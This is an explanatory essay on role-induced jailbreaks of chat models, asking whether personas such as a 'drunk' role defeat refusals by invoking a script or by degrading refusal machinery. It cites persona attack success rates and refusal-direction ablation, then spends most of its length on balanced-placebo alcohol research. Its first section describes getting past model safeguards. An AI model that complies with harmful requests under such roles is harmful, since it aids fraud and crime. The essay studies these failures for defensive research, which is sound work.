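# Separating framing effects from genuine mechanism in role-induced safety failures

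## What are the two explanations of a role-induced safety failure?

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous or criminal help. Suppose a user asks a model for a plan to run a fraudulent charity, and the model refuses. The user repeats the request with an added instruction to answer as a drunk person, and the model writes the plan. Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026), in *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, found that a drunk role makes several models more likely to comply. The request and the model are the same both times, so the role must be responsible somehow. It may signal that the next words belong to someone who says reckless things, so the model writes what such a person would say. Or it may interfere with the process inside the model that leads from a harmful request to a refusal.

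### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, the model processes a huge amount of human text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until the model predicts well what comes next in a document. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that good prediction requires some model of people, since the next line of a story about two rival colleagues depends on what each wants. They compare the pre-trained model to an author who can write many characters.

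In the second stage, post-training, developers take conversations between a user and an assistant and adjust the weights so that the assistant's replies are helpful, accurate and harmless. At this stage the model learns to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal. Marks and colleagues think post-training keeps the author and refines one character, the assistant, whom the author writes by default. They are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour this idea explains.

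A persona is a character or state that a prompt asks a model to adopt, such as a pirate, a lawyer or a drunk. It is usually part of a role-play prompt, which also sets a scenario for the request and gives instructions for the response. Most role-play prompts are harmless, but one that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse is a jailbreak, a term for any technique that gets past a model's safeguards.

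Researchers score jailbreaks by their attack success rate. They send a fixed set of harmful requests, a judge (a person or a second model) labels each reply, and the rate is the fraction of requests the model answers. Incoherent text should not count as an answer, even though it contains no refusal. This matters in experiments that disturb a model enough to make its writing incoherent.

Personas can raise this rate substantially. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested 1,100 pairings of a persona with a harmful question on three models from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the model, the questions drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the persona and 0.5% to 4.5% of the time without it. The personas came from a dataset built to contain characters likely to comply, so these figures apply to hostile roles and are weak evidence about roles in general.

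### Activations, steering and the refusal direction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable concepts.

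Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that corresponds to refusal. They ran models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

When they added r to the activations on a harmless instruction, changing x to x + r, the models refused it. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they instead removed the part of each activation that lay along r, models that had refused nearly every harmful request began to answer such requests. The result held across 13 openly available chat models. Adding a chosen direction to the activations while a model runs is called steering, and r is called the refusal direction.

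In later work, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 test sets, which ranged from hate speech to questions with missing information. The cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet steering along any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. A single "refusal direction" can therefore be used to control refusal, but it is a poor description of everything that happens when a model refuses.

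Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction for the harmfulness of a request and a different one for refusing it. Steering along the harmfulness direction can lead a model to treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the request. A model can therefore recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it, so evidence that it recognised the harm doesn't by itself favour either explanation of the drunk model.

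### The script account and the degradation account

Human writing is full of drunks who blurt out secrets, villains who explain their schemes, and people who make excuses for them. A model trained on that writing learns the pattern as a script. According to the script account, a role calls up this script, which changes what the model treats as a fitting reply. The safety machinery still works in this account, and it would produce a refusal if the character were someone who would refuse.

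On the degradation account, the role impairs the process that produces refusals. The model still registers the harm, but this no longer reliably leads to a refusal, and when it doesn't, the model complies. The role's meaning matters only to the extent that some meanings disrupt this process more than others.

Marks and colleagues compare one kind of jailbreak to changing how a character behaves by getting the story's author drunk. These jailbreaks are strings of near-gibberish found by automated search, and it is hard to believe that they would make any fictional character more obliging. Although role-induced failures involve a different kind of attack, the comparison helps distinguish their two explanations. The script account describes a sober author writing a drunk character, while the degradation account describes a drunk author.

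Both explanations are causal claims, so they disagree about what would happen if an experimenter changed one thing and held the rest fixed. If the role's meaning changes but the activations shift just as far as before, the script account predicts a different rate of compliance, and the degradation account predicts much the same rate. If the size of the shift changes but the meaning stays the same, the script account predicts much the same rate, and the degradation account predicts a different one. The disagreement also matters in practice, because a developer who believes the script account would teach the model which permissions a role does not carry, and that might do little if the model's refusals fail for some other reason.

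### Why "framing or mechanism" cannot mean "text or physics"

A prompt can affect the reply only by changing activations. The evidence therefore can't be sorted by medium, with prompts counted as framing because they are only words and activation edits counted as mechanism because they are physical.

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove that adding the right vector to a token already in the text can produce exactly the same output from an attention head as adding a new token to the prompt. An attention head is a small part of a model that lets the computation at one token draw on other tokens. The result holds under certain conditions and with the surrounding activations held fixed. The same vector works for a whole family of inputs. Outside that family, the error is at most proportional to the distance from it, and longer prompts are generally harder to match. The proof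 covers one layer at a time and does not extend to a whole model.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, come to a similar view from behaviour. They describe a model as having a degree of belief in a concept c, for instance that it is answering as a narcissist, against the alternative c′ that it is not. For a prompt x, the ordinary rule for updating beliefs gives:

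log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first term on the right is the belief before the prompt arrives, and the second is the evidence from the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering shifts the first term, while examples in the prompt build up the second. Because the terms add, a little steering and a few examples can together change a model's behavior when neither would alone. They tested this on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, using steering of varying strength and up to 128 example answers that fit a persona. Across five personas, the fitted formula predicted the model's answers on held-out data with an average correlation of 0.98. Those answers were yes or no responses to statements about character, which differs from complying with a harmful request. "Belief" here is a quantity in a statistical description and doesn't imply that the model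 has a mind.

Evidence from inside the model can fit both explanations. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found that when a role-play prompt overturns a refusal, the internal contrast between harmful and harmless requests stays strong at the words of the request but weakens at the point where the answer begins. This pattern would appear if the link between harm and refusal were damaged, but also if the link were intact and the model were writing a character who does not refuse. Telling the two explanations apart requires finding out which computation changes and whether the role's meaning causes the change.

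### Predictions that separate the accounts

One way to distinguish the two explanations is to give the model a virtuous role. If roles work through scripts, a model playing a conscientious person should refuse more harmful requests than it does by default. If any departure from the default assistant weakens refusal, the model should refuse fewer, as it would when playing a drunk.

Lu and colleagues found mixed evidence for the degradation explanation. They gave models one of 275 roles in the first exchange of a conversation and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the role had moved the activations from those of the default assistant, the more often the model gave a harmful answer, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. This fits the degradation explanation. But the "angel" and "demon" roles lay at about the same distance, and the demon gave more harmful answers, which distance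 alone cannot explain.

Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, used roles as a defence. Telling the model DeepSeek-V3 that it was privately also a mother and a school principal cut its unsafe answers on one benchmark from 81.4% to 59.0%. Their headline figure of 3.6% also required critics, in the same roles, to send answers back for revision. The script account predicts a drop. But the prompt also told the model to be harmless and to respect the values of those roles, so some of the drop may come from plain instruction. A list of principles with no role did slightly better on the same model, at 53.2%. A model that already refuses 99% of requests also has little room to improve with a virtuous role, so the test needs requests that the model refuses only some of the time.

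Testing unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic, can't always settle whether a model playing a drunk is acting or damaged. General damage should affect the model's arithmetic as well as its refusals, so correct sums are evidence against it. They don't rule out selective damage, since Arditi and colleagues removed refusal with little effect on other abilities. Wrong sums are also ambiguous, because a model acting drunk would be expected to make mistakes. A lost ability is more informative when the role gives the model no reason to lose it.

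A more direct test replaces the role with a meaningless disturbance of equal size. An experimenter can measure the distance between the model's activations with and without the role, then shift the activations by the same distance in a random direction. If compliance rises by a similar amount, the role's meaning was not needed to produce the effect. If it does not rise, that counts only against the simplest version of the degradation account, in which any disturbance of that size weakens refusal. The role might still do damage by shifting the activations in one particular direction, which a random shift would almost always miss. Large random shifts also tend to produce nonsense, so counting every reply without a refusal as compliance would exaggerate the evidence for degradation.

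The last prediction concerns adding one sentence to an otherwise unchanged role, saying that the character, though drunk, still refuses harmful requests. If the role worked by granting permission, withdrawing that permission should restore refusal. If the role impaired the process that produces refusals, the model can process the sentence and still fail to refuse. A reminder about harm might raise refusal under any circumstances, so the experiment also needs a control with the same sentence but no role. The relevant measure is how much more the sentence raises refusal with the role than without it.

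These tests don't require one explanation to cover every case. A role might invoke a permissive script and also shift the activations in a way that makes refusal less reliable, even for requests the script does not excuse. The revoking sentence would then restore only part of the lost refusal. The contribution of each process could differ between a drunk and a villain, or between a small model and a large one, so a sensible experiment would estimate both.

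### The same question about alcohol

People who have been drinking overshare, give away confidences and do things they regret. Alcohol acts on the brain, but drinkers also know they have been drinking, and most grew up with stories about what drink excuses. In ordinary life the drug and the belief occur together, so watching people in bars cannot show which one causes the behavior. Psychologists separated them by varying what people were told they drank independently of what they actually drank. A prompt telling a chat model that it is drunk supplies only the story, with no equivalent of the alcohol. To learn what a drug would do, an experimenter needs a substitute for it, such as a disturbance to the model's activations or weights that leaves the prompt unchanged.

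## How does a balanced placebo design separate belief from drug?

In an ordinary placebo trial of alcohol, the experimenter tells every subject that the drink contains alcohol, then gives some vodka and tonic and the rest plain tonic. Both groups believe they are drinking alcohol, so any difference between them should come from the alcohol itself. But the trial can't measure the effect of that belief, because no group believes its drink is alcohol-free. If everyone becomes loud and indiscreet because they think they are drunk, the two groups look alike.

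Some researchers add a control group that expects tonic and gets tonic. *Effects of Alcohol on Human Aggression* (Bushman and Cooper, 1990) explains that comparing the placebo group with this control group shows how the belief affects people with no alcohol in their blood. The design still lacks a group that drinks alcohol but believes it hasn't. Without that group, researchers have to assume that alcohol has the same effect whether or not people know they drank it. Drug trials in general rely on this assumption, according to the review *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses*. If a drug works differently on people who believe they are taking it, subtracting the placebo result from the drug result gives the wrong answer.

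### The four cells

The balanced placebo design includes the missing group. Marlatt, Demming and Reid published an influential early example in 1973, in a study of alcoholism. According to *Loss of Control Drinking In Alcoholics* (Miller, 1995), the dominant theory at the time was that alcoholics inevitably lose control after any alcohol, because of a physical reaction to ethanol. But knowing that they are drinking could also cause the loss of control, so Marlatt and colleagues varied the drink and the belief separately and measured how much people then drank. Telling the alcoholics that they were drinking alcohol made them drink more, but alcohol in the first drink did not.

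The design has two factors: what the experimenter says the glass contains and what it actually contains. Researchers randomly assign each subject to one of the four combinations. Suppose they then score how indiscreet each subject is in conversation, from 0 to 10. The table gives invented mean scores for the four groups, or cells.

| | Got tonic | Got alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| **Told tonic** | Control (C): 4.0 | Anti-placebo (A): 4.5 |
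| **Told alcohol** | Placebo (P): 6.0 | Both (B): 6.5 |

People in the placebo cell (P) believe they drank alcohol but did not, while people in the anti-placebo cell (A) drank alcohol but believe they did not. In the control cell (C), people neither drank alcohol nor believe they did. Subtracting C from P gives the effect of the belief in sober people, and subtracting C from A gives the effect of alcohol in people who think they are sober.

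### Main effects and the interaction

Each factor can be measured twice, once at each level of the other factor. Averaging the two measurements gives what statisticians call a main effect:

effect of being told = [(P − C) + (B − A)] / 2 = [2.0 + 2.0] / 2 = 2.0

effect of the drink = [(A − C) + (B − P)] / 2 = [0.5 + 0.5] / 2 = 0.5

The interaction is the difference between the effect of the drink in people who expect alcohol and its effect in people who don't:

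interaction = (B − P) − (A − C) = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

In this example, an ordinary placebo trial would compare 6.5 with 6.0 and correctly measure alcohol's effect as 0.5 points, but it would not measure the much larger effect of the belief. Someone comparing drinkers with non-drinkers in a bar would compare 6.5 with 4.0 and attribute the full 2.5-point difference to alcohol, although four fifths of it comes from the belief.

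If the invented score for B is raised from 6.5 to 8.5, alcohol still adds 0.5 in people who think they are sober, but it adds 2.5 in people who think they are drinking, so the interaction is 2.0. The main effects become 3.0 for being told and 1.5 for the drink, and neither matches the effect in any group. An ordinary placebo trial would show that alcohol adds 2.5, which is true only for people who think they are drinking it. Researchers should therefore check the interaction before interpreting the main effects.

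Enck, Klosterhalfen and Zipfel (2011), in *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response*, give a shorter test for whether the effects are additive. They subtract the anti-placebo response from the response of people who expected and got the drug, then check whether the result equals the placebo response. With the raw scores in the table, this would compare 2.0 with 6.0 and wrongly suggest a large interaction. The test works only if the researcher first subtracts the control score from the placebo score, so it still needs all four cells.

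Interactions are also harder to estimate than main effects. With n people per cell and a standard deviation of σ (the spread of individual scores), the standard error is σ/√n for a main effect and 2σ/√n for the interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as a main effect therefore takes four times as many people. With 20 people per cell, the 95% margin of error on the interaction is almost 0.9 standard deviations, so failing to find an interaction in a small experiment does not show that the effects add.

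Whether an interaction exists can depend on whether effects are measured in points or percentages. In the original table, telling people their drink contains alcohol adds 2 points whatever is in the glass. That is a 50% rise for people who got tonic and 44% for people who got alcohol, so a researcher who works in percentages would find a small interaction in the same data.

### Disguising the drinks

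This arithmetic relies on people believing what they are told about the drink. Colloff and Flowe (2016), in *The effects of acute alcohol intoxication on the cognitive mechanisms*, ran the full design with 100 women in a study of memory for faces. They aimed for a blood alcohol concentration of 0.06% in the women who got alcohol; the legal limit for driving in most US states is 0.08%. The alcoholic drinks were one part vodka to five parts tonic. The researchers put vodka-soaked limes in every drink and vodka round the rim of every cup, so that even plain tonic smelled and tasted of alcohol. Each cup's label matched what the woman was supposed to believe, and the researcher who served the drinks did not know what was in them. Everyone took repeated breath tests, which the researchers described as standard procedure, so being tested did not reveal whether a drink contained alcohol.

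Other researchers did more to make the placebo drink convincing. In *Empirically based comparisons of the reliability and validity of common quantification approaches*, subjects in the placebo group watched the experimenter pour water from a vodka bottle into their juice. Out of sight, the experimenters also misted the drink with alcohol and floated 2 ml on top. The control group got only juice. The placebo and control groups therefore differed in what they smelled and tasted as well as in what they believed. Rohsenow and Lawson (1982), in *False Blood Alcohol Feedback for the Balanced Placebo Design*, describe another aid, an instrument that gives subjects a false reading of their blood alcohol.

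An experimenter who knows what participants drank can also give it away to them or treat them differently. When Bushman and Cooper pooled experiments on aggression, the average difference between alcohol and placebo groups was 0.28 standard deviations where the experimenter did not know who had received what, and 0.76 where the experimenter knew. The studies differed in other ways too, so this comparison can't prove that the experimenters' knowledge caused the gap, but the gap is large enough to make unblinded results hard to trust.

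### Checking what people believed

Researchers test the deception with a manipulation check, which usually means asking subjects what they think they drank. The answers depend heavily on how and when researchers ask. In *Using Placebo Beverages in Group Alcohol Studies* (2018), 240 people drank placebos in groups of three and later estimated how much alcohol their drinks had contained. More than 99% reported consuming some. *Alcohol and morality* first explained the purpose of the study to subjects and then asked which group they thought they had been in, with "you told me it was alcohol but it wasn't" as one of the options. In the placebo group, 65.8% correctly chose it. Some may have realized at the time that their drink had no alcohol, but others may have worked it out only when the question mentioned the possibility.

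Subjects may also say what they think the experimenter wants to hear, which psychologists call experimenter demand. Sayette and colleagues (1994), in *An Evaluation of the Balanced Placebo Design in Alcohol Administration Research*, gave subjects a questionnaire that measures how much a person tries to make a good impression. In the anti-placebo cell, scores were related to whether the deception appeared to have worked, which suggests that some subjects who appeared to be deceived were just being agreeable. They found no such relationship in the placebo cell. Knight, Barbaree and Boland tried to measure the influence of demand in 1986, but a published reply, *Alcohol and the Balanced-Placebo Design*, argued that their method was inadequate for this.

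Bègue, Subra and colleagues (2008), in *A message in a bottle*, tried to make it easier for subjects to answer honestly. The subjects, all men, thought they were tasting products for a food company. Two to six hours after the drinks, a new experimenter asked them about the session, pretending not to know what anyone had consumed. The men could then give their opinion without contradicting the person who had told them what was in the glass.

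### Why the anti-placebo cell fails at higher doses

It is much easier to convince a sober person that they have drunk alcohol than to convince a drunk person that they haven't. Using a moderate dose, Sayette and colleagues found that only 6% of their placebo group saw through the deception, while 44% of the anti-placebo group, who were given alcohol but told they weren't, reported having drunk at least some. In *The balanced placebo design*, Lyvers and Maltzman (1991) put 20 people in each cell and used enough vodka to produce a peak blood alcohol level of 0.05%. Subjects in the anti-placebo cell rated the amount of alcohol in their drink according to what was in the glass rather than what they had been told. According to Bègue and colleagues, 60% or even 90% of subjects were suspicious in some earlier studies.

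People who drink tonic but are told it contains alcohol can mistake ordinary warmth or slight light-headedness for the effects of alcohol. It is harder to deceive people who have drunk several vodkas and been told they had no alcohol, because their sensations are stronger and contradict what the experimenter said. Lowering the dose would protect the deception, but the alcohol might then be too weak to affect behaviour. Lyvers and Maltzman concluded that the design cannot measure the effects of belief and alcohol independently at doses large enough to matter.

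Some researchers have tried to make the "told no alcohol, given alcohol" cell more believable by giving people another explanation for how they feel. In *Improving credibility of instructions in the balanced placebo design*, 42 people reached an alcohol level of about 0.055% after being told that they would get no alcohol. The experimenters told some of them that a second, fake drug would cause the sensations. This group reported less intoxication than people who heard no explanation, though they were no less physically impaired, and they doubted the instructions less often and later. However, they believed they were under the influence of another drug rather than in a normal state, and that belief could change behaviour too.

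Bègue and colleagues instead told the men in their anti-placebo groups that they were trying a new product for people who like the taste of alcohol but want to avoid drinking it. Loud music and tasks drew the men's attention away from bodily sensations. The experiment crossed three target alcohol levels (zero, 0.05% and 0.1%) with three levels that the men were led to expect. The researchers identified only two suspicious men in the anti-placebo groups and four in the placebo groups. The cover story was unusually good, but the long delay before the researchers checked for suspicion might also have kept these numbers low, since men who had sobered up could have forgotten how drunk they felt. More recently, *Intoxication without anticipation* used a new way of masking grain alcohol for its anti-placebo group, in a four-cell experiment with 100 people.

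Bègue and colleagues dropped the six suspicious men from the analysis, which probably made little difference because there were so few. Excluding 44% would be a serious problem. The people who see through an anti-placebo drink are likely to be those who feel the alcohol most, so removing them leaves a group that is unusually resistant to it. The groups are then no longer random samples of the same population, and alcohol's effect will look weaker than it is.

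### Believing that one has drunk, and beliefs about drink

The instruction changes whether people think their glass contains alcohol, but not what they think alcohol does. Psychologists call beliefs about alcohol's effects "expectancies", although many papers also use "expectancy" for the instruction itself.

Two people can both be sure they have drunk vodka while one thinks it makes people aggressive and the other thinks it makes them sleepy. If being told they drank alcohol raises half the subjects' scores by 2 points and lowers the other half's by 2, the design gives an average effect of zero, even though the belief affected everyone. A researcher interested in these expectancies has to measure them separately, preferably before the drinking starts, and see whether they predict how each person responds to the instruction.

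Ideas about alcohol can also affect people who know they have drunk no alcohol. Bègue and colleagues describe experiments in which Bartholow and Heinz showed people advertisements for either alcohol or other products. Those who saw the alcohol advertisements then judged another person's behaviour as more hostile. If every cup smelled of vodka, a balanced placebo design would not detect this kind of influence, because the smell would affect all four groups.

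### The active placebo problem

In the formulas, the instruction changes only belief and the drink changes only the body. But people also form beliefs about what they drank from how their bodies feel. Enck and colleagues describe the same difficulty in medical trials, where patients who feel side effects realise that they have the real drug. The benefit of expecting treatment then grows in the drug group and shrinks in the placebo group. One solution is an active placebo, which imitates a drug's side effects without its main effect, but it may itself affect whatever the trial is measuring. The problem is worse with alcohol, because feeling drunk reveals what was in the drink and is also part of what researchers want to study.

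The invented scores from the table can show how much damage this does. Suppose that believing one has drunk adds 2.0, that alcohol adds 0.5, and that people act on what they believe rather than on what they heard. Now apply the failure rates from Sayette and colleagues:

A = 4.0 + 0.5 + (0.44 × 2.0) = 5.38

P = 4.0 + (0.94 × 2.0) = 5.88

C and B stay at 4.0 and 6.5. The formulas now give 1.50 for the effect of being told, 1.00 for the effect of alcohol, and −0.76 for the interaction. The estimated effect of alcohol has doubled and an interaction has appeared, only because some people guessed correctly.

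The extra half point is an error only if the aim is to measure what alcohol does apart from belief. In a study of how alcohol affects drinkers in ordinary life, feeling drunk and acting accordingly is part of the effect.

The instruction also affects the body. The 240 placebo drinkers in *Using Placebo Beverages in Group Alcohol Studies* felt more intoxicated and more stimulated after drinking, so the placebo cell involves more than a belief. Regular drinkers may also have learned to counteract alcohol. *Is Behavioral Tolerance Learned?* describes experiments in which researchers gave people alcohol over several sessions and then secretly replaced it with a placebo. The subjects then performed faster and better, as if they were correcting for a drug that wasn't there. This compensation makes an alcohol group look worse next to a placebo group than next to a control group, which is how Bushman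 and Cooper explain such a pattern in the studies of aggression.

### How researchers use the design now

Many alcohol researchers now leave out the anti-placebo cell. *Moderate acute alcohol use impairs intentional inhibition rather than stimulus-driven inhibition* cites the difficulty of creating it, while *The effect of alcohol and placebo on post-error adjustments* cites ethics and states that the placebo group is enough to separate physical from psychological effects. The placebo group is enough only if the two effects don't interact. With three cells, a researcher can calculate P − C and B − P, but not the interaction. In the invented example where B was 8.5, a three-cell experiment would put the effect of alcohol at 2.5 and would not show that it falls to 0.5 in people who don't know they are drinking.

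The design raises a reasonable ethical worry, because the experimenter lies to half the subjects and some of them drink alcohol without knowing it. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* treats it as the clearest example of the conflict between placebo research and research ethics. Bègue and colleagues obtained a kind of indirect consent by asking the men in advance about 30 foods and ingredients, including alcohol, and excluding anyone who objected to alcohol. Enck and colleagues recommend authorised deception, in which people agree beforehand to being given some misleading information. They cite a trial of placebo pain relief in which such consent did not spoil the results.

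They also describe a half-balanced version that doesn't use the drug. Everyone gets a placebo, and half are told it is the drug. Like telling a chat model that it is drunk, this measures the effect of being told but can't measure the effect of the drug itself.

*Understanding alcohol expectancy effects* (2006) covers a 2005 symposium on what placebo groups can show. Jeanette Norris and colleagues concluded from a review of studies of women that being told they have drunk alcohol affects only a few areas of their behaviour. Maria Testa and Antonia Abbey presented evidence that people who think they have been drinking may watch a social situation more carefully to compensate for the impairment they expect. John Curtin found that placebo drinkers sometimes performed better for a similar reason. If people do compensate in this way, a placebo group that behaves just like a control group may contain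 two effects that cancel out, one from acting drunk and one from being careful.

The direction of the expectancy effect still varies in later work. *The Influence of Placebo Effect on Craving and Cognitive Performance* (Galindo, Navarro and Cavas, 2020) reviewed 17 studies of alcohol, caffeine and nicotine published between 2009 and 2019. Expecting alcohol increased craving and made it harder for people to hold back a response, especially when they had also drunk some. In people who had drunk none, the expectation left reaction times unchanged or slowed them, whereas Curtin's placebo drinkers had improved.

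## Do people break rules because they are drunk or because they think they are?

The social scientists Craig MacAndrew and Robert Edgerton argued in *Drunken Comportment* (1969) that people learn how to be drunk. They described how differently drunk people behave from one society to another. This variation counts against the theory they were attacking, which TIME's *Behavior* page summarised as the idea that alcohol anaesthetises the higher centres of the brain and lets a primitive self out. If that were all alcohol did, drunk people should behave in much the same way everywhere. MacAndrew and Edgerton also argued that many societies treat drinking as "time out", when the usual rules are relaxed. A drinker in such a society may misbehave because people tolerate it from someone who is drunk, whatever alcohol does to the brain.

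Room and Collins published the proceedings of a 1981 conference on this idea as *Alcohol and Disinhibition*. The sociologist Harry Levine told the conference that eighteenth-century Americans thought alcohol made people clumsy, and that only in the nineteenth century did they come to believe it made people violent. The anthropologist Mac Marshall had found that on Truk, in the Pacific, drinking was linked to violence only among people in particular social roles. In a review, Room (2001) added that some societies liken intoxication to possession by spirits, which also shifts responsibility away from the drinker.

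Comparisons between societies are good evidence that drunken behavior varies more than the drug does. They can't rule out that the drug contributes, because societies also differ in how much people drink and with whom, and researchers can't run a placebo control on a whole community.

### Drink as an excuse

Bègue, Subra and colleagues, who ran the disguised-cocktail experiment in the last section, describe a theory that belief might matter because most people think alcohol causes aggression, so a person who wants to break a rule can expect less blame after drinking. Room and Collins give the example of a defendant in Abscam, an FBI bribery sting, who explained, "I was drinking FBI bourbon, big glasses of it."

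It is less clear that the excuse works. According to Room and Collins, American courts often accepted drunkenness as a partial excuse for killing someone. But the Institute of Alcohol Studies reports research in which intoxication made prison sentences for assault more likely and longer, more so for women than for men. Quigley and Leonard (2006), in *Alcohol Expectancies and Intoxicated Aggression*, reviewed studies of what people believe about drunken behaviour. The studies found that people think intoxication causes aggression, more in others than in themselves, but did not settle whether they blame a drunk person less. Quigley and Leonard therefore found it hard to accept the excuse as an explanation of drunken aggression.

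The lack of a reliable excuse mainly weakens the version of MacAndrew and Edgerton's argument in which drunk people misbehave because they expect to be forgiven. A man who thinks he is drunk may instead shout because he has learned that drunk men shout, without considering whether he will be blamed. In that case, whether a judge would forgive him makes little difference to his behavior.

### Alcohol as impairment

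The oldest rival theory is direct disinhibition, in which alcohol suppresses the part of the brain that normally holds aggression back. Bushman and Cooper quote a 1956 description of alcohol as "paralyzing the brakes". If this theory is right, alcohol should make people more aggressive even when they think they have drunk only tonic.

Steele and Southwick proposed a subtler kind of impairment in *Alcohol and social behavior I* (1985). Restraint takes mental work, such as foreseeing consequences and remembering standards, and they suggested that alcohol makes people less able to do it. The effect should be largest when a person has strong reasons both to act and to hold back. Alcohol should have little effect on someone who has no wish to hit anybody, but it should make a furious person much more likely to hit if the thought of arrest would normally stop him.

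A related theory, alcohol myopia, says that alcohol narrows attention, so whatever is most noticeable influences a drunk person more than a sober one. Wagner, Sevincer and colleagues (2018) tested this in three laboratory studies of gambling. They gave people alcohol or a placebo, and showed some people the low chances of winning in large letters. Drunk people who saw the large letters gambled less persistently, or with less risk, than sober people did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if alcohol simply removed restraint.

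Experiments on aggression have produced similar results. Most use a competition in which each player sets the electric shock his opponent will get for reacting too slowly. The opponent is usually fictitious, and the experimenter decides in advance who wins each round. In a 1985 experiment by Jeavons and Taylor, summarised by Bushman and Cooper, drunk men set shocks 0.93 standard deviations higher than men on a placebo. The difference disappeared when the experimenters introduced a norm of low aggression. In 1988, Taylor and Sears tested the effect of urging men to be more aggressive. The drunk and placebo groups behaved alike when nobody urged them, but the drunk men were more aggressive by 0.12 standard deviations under mild pressure and by 0.31 under strong pressure.

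These results make it harder to use obedience to a rule as a test for impairment. The men in Jeavons and Taylor's experiment had really drunk alcohol, but a clear norm was still enough to make them comply. A drinker who behaves well again after a reminder may therefore have been impaired, not just using alcohol as an excuse. An impaired person may follow a rule very well as long as it is the most noticeable thing in the situation.

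### Bushman and Cooper's four comparisons

Bushman and Cooper's 1990 meta-analysis pooled 30 experiments on men who described themselves as social drinkers. It compared aggression between groups from the balanced placebo design. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column covers only the experiments that had all four groups.

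| Comparison | All 30 experiments | Four-group experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (and told so) vs control | 0.25 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.14 (−0.09 to 0.36) |
| Alcohol (and told so) vs placebo | 0.61 (0.51 to 0.70) | 0.31 (0.09 to 0.54) |
| Anti-placebo vs control | 0.06 (−0.17 to 0.29) | 0.06 (−0.17 to 0.29) |
| Placebo vs control | 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.29) | −0.13 (−0.35 to 0.10) |

The middle column doesn't add up. If placebo drinkers are 0.10 more aggressive than controls, and alcohol drinkers are 0.61 more aggressive than placebo drinkers, alcohol drinkers should be about 0.71 more aggressive than controls, but the figure is 0.25. This is mainly because the rows draw on different experiments, and those that compared only two of the groups tended to find larger effects. The positive placebo effect seems to come from one experiment by Alioto in 1974, which found very large differences. In experiments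 that included all three groups, placebo drinkers were slightly less aggressive than controls, as the last column shows.

The pattern is still puzzling after this correction. Neither the anti-placebo group, who drank alcohol but were told they hadn't, nor the placebo group, who only thought they had drunk it, was more aggressive than the control group. Direct disinhibition predicts more aggression in the anti-placebo group, and an effect of belief predicts more in the placebo group. Yet people who drank alcohol and knew it were more aggressive than the placebo group.

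Placebo drinkers may have been calmer than controls because they had learned to compensate for alcohol's effects, a possibility Bushman and Cooper considered. But then the anti-placebo group should have been especially aggressive, since they got the drug without the cues that trigger compensation.

Suspicion explains more of the pattern. Taylor and Leonard argued in 1983 that anti-placebo subjects notice the experimenter has lied to them and begin to watch their own behaviour. Placebo subjects might also become suspicious when they expect to feel drunk and don't. Bushman and Cooper looked at how subjects answered questions about their drinks. Alcohol content affected the answers in three of the four studies that compared anti-placebo and control groups, and in 10 of the 13 alcohol and placebo studies that reported such a check. Subjects had apparently often realised they were being deceived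 about their drinks. Suspicion would make both deceived groups more careful and not affect the groups told the truth, which is roughly what the table shows.

It is also possible that alcohol and belief have to occur together, as Bushman and Cooper cautiously suggest. That would be an interaction, and the four-group experiments allow a rough estimate of it. With B for people who expected and got alcohol, P for placebo, A for anti-placebo and C for control:

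interaction = (B − P) − (A − C) = 0.31 − 0.06 = 0.25

If the two differences are independent, the confidence intervals in the table imply a margin of error of about 0.32 for the interaction, so it could be anywhere from slightly below zero to more than half a standard deviation. The real uncertainty is larger, because only four studies supplied the twelve anti-placebo results. The data are too limited to show that alcohol works only on people who know they are drinking, even though the table may seem to show this.

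Bushman and Cooper concluded that alcohol does cause aggression. They thought the comparison between alcohol and control groups gave the best estimate, because drinkers in ordinary life have both the drug and the belief, and because nobody in those two groups is deceived. But in experiments where the experimenter didn't know who had drunk what, the difference between the groups was −0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with 0.46 in the other experiments. This classification is rough, because only 37% of the reports included any information on whether the experimenter knew, but the better-controlled experiments give little support to the overall estimate.

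The type of choice also mattered. Alcohol raised aggression by 0.56 standard deviations over the control group when men had to respond aggressively in some way, but by only 0.04 when they could choose a harmless response. A man who picks a stronger shock in a game that requires shocks is being harsh within the rules. Most of these experiments did not test whether alcohol makes a man break a rule he would otherwise keep.

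### Exum's verdict and the hot sauce experiment

Exum reviewed seven meta-analyses in *Alcohol and Aggression* (2006) and concluded that alcohol causes aggression and that people's beliefs about drinking have a negligible effect. But direct disinhibition did not fit the results well either. Exum preferred an indirect model, in which alcohol weakens a person's usual control and aggression follows when something in the situation provokes it. Bushman had reached a similar conclusion in *Effects of alcohol on human aggression. Validity of proposed explanations* (1997).

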